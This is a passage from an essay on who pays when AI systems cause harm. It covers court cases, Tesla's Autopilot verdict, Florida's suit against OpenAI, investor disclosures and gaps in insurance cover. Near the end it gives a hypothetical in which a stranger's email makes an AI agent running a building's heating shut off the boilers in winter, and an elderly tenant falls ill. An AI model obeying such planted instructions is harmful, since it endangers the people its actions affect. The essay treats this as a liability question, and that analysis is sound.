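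Schneier's main examples are a German court that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and a Canadian case in which Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had promised. In both, the company offered its own AI to the public. These cases are good reasons to hold an owner responsible for its system, but they don't show that a separate developer should pay as well. The argument for making the developer pay is that only it can change the model for everybody, as with the data check that 1,000 owners could not carry out.

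The business groups supporting Tesla fear that broad liability would have the opposite effect. They say the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety feature without several others, and that manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out. Drivers who would have benefited from those features won't be able to sue, because nobody can tell who they are. This is a serious drawback, and juries may well overlook it because they see only the people who were hurt.

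But the argument works better for some precautions than for others. Tesla could already have stopped drivers from turning on Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, so liability for not doing so would hardly discourage invention. Nobody yet knows how to make a language model ignore every planted instruction. If courts made developers pay for every successful injection, developers would have to insure against a problem that more care can't fully solve. It would be more reasonable for courts to ask whether the developer had used the best defences available and told owners how often those defences failed.

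Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, as PPC Land (2026) reports. Less than six weeks later, he asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict against Tesla. A lawyer can defend both positions, because one product may be defective and another not, but they suggest that views about liability depend a good deal on which company would have to pay.

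### Investors and insurers

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors about its main legal risks. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that the law on liability for autonomous AI is unsettled. Companies word such warnings cautiously to protect themselves, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects to lose, but it does mean that a leading developer of agents won't promise its investors that customers will bear the losses.

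Insurers usually divide losses roughly along the line between misuse and abuse. A general liability policy covers a business that accidentally injures someone or damages their property, which could include an accident caused by staff misusing a machine. A cyber policy covers the cost of an attack by outsiders, such as restoring systems and notifying people whose data the attackers took, though some cyber policies also cover mistakes by employees.

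Since January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, has offered American insurers optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Many cyber policies don't cover bodily injury. Suppose a landlord has both kinds of policy and uses an AI agent to run the heating in a block of flats. A stranger's email tells the agent to turn off the boilers in winter, and an elderly tenant becomes seriously ill. The first insurer could refuse to pay because generative AI was involved, and the second because the tenant's loss is a bodily injury. The landlord would then have to pay the tenant itself, or try to recover some of the money from the developer.
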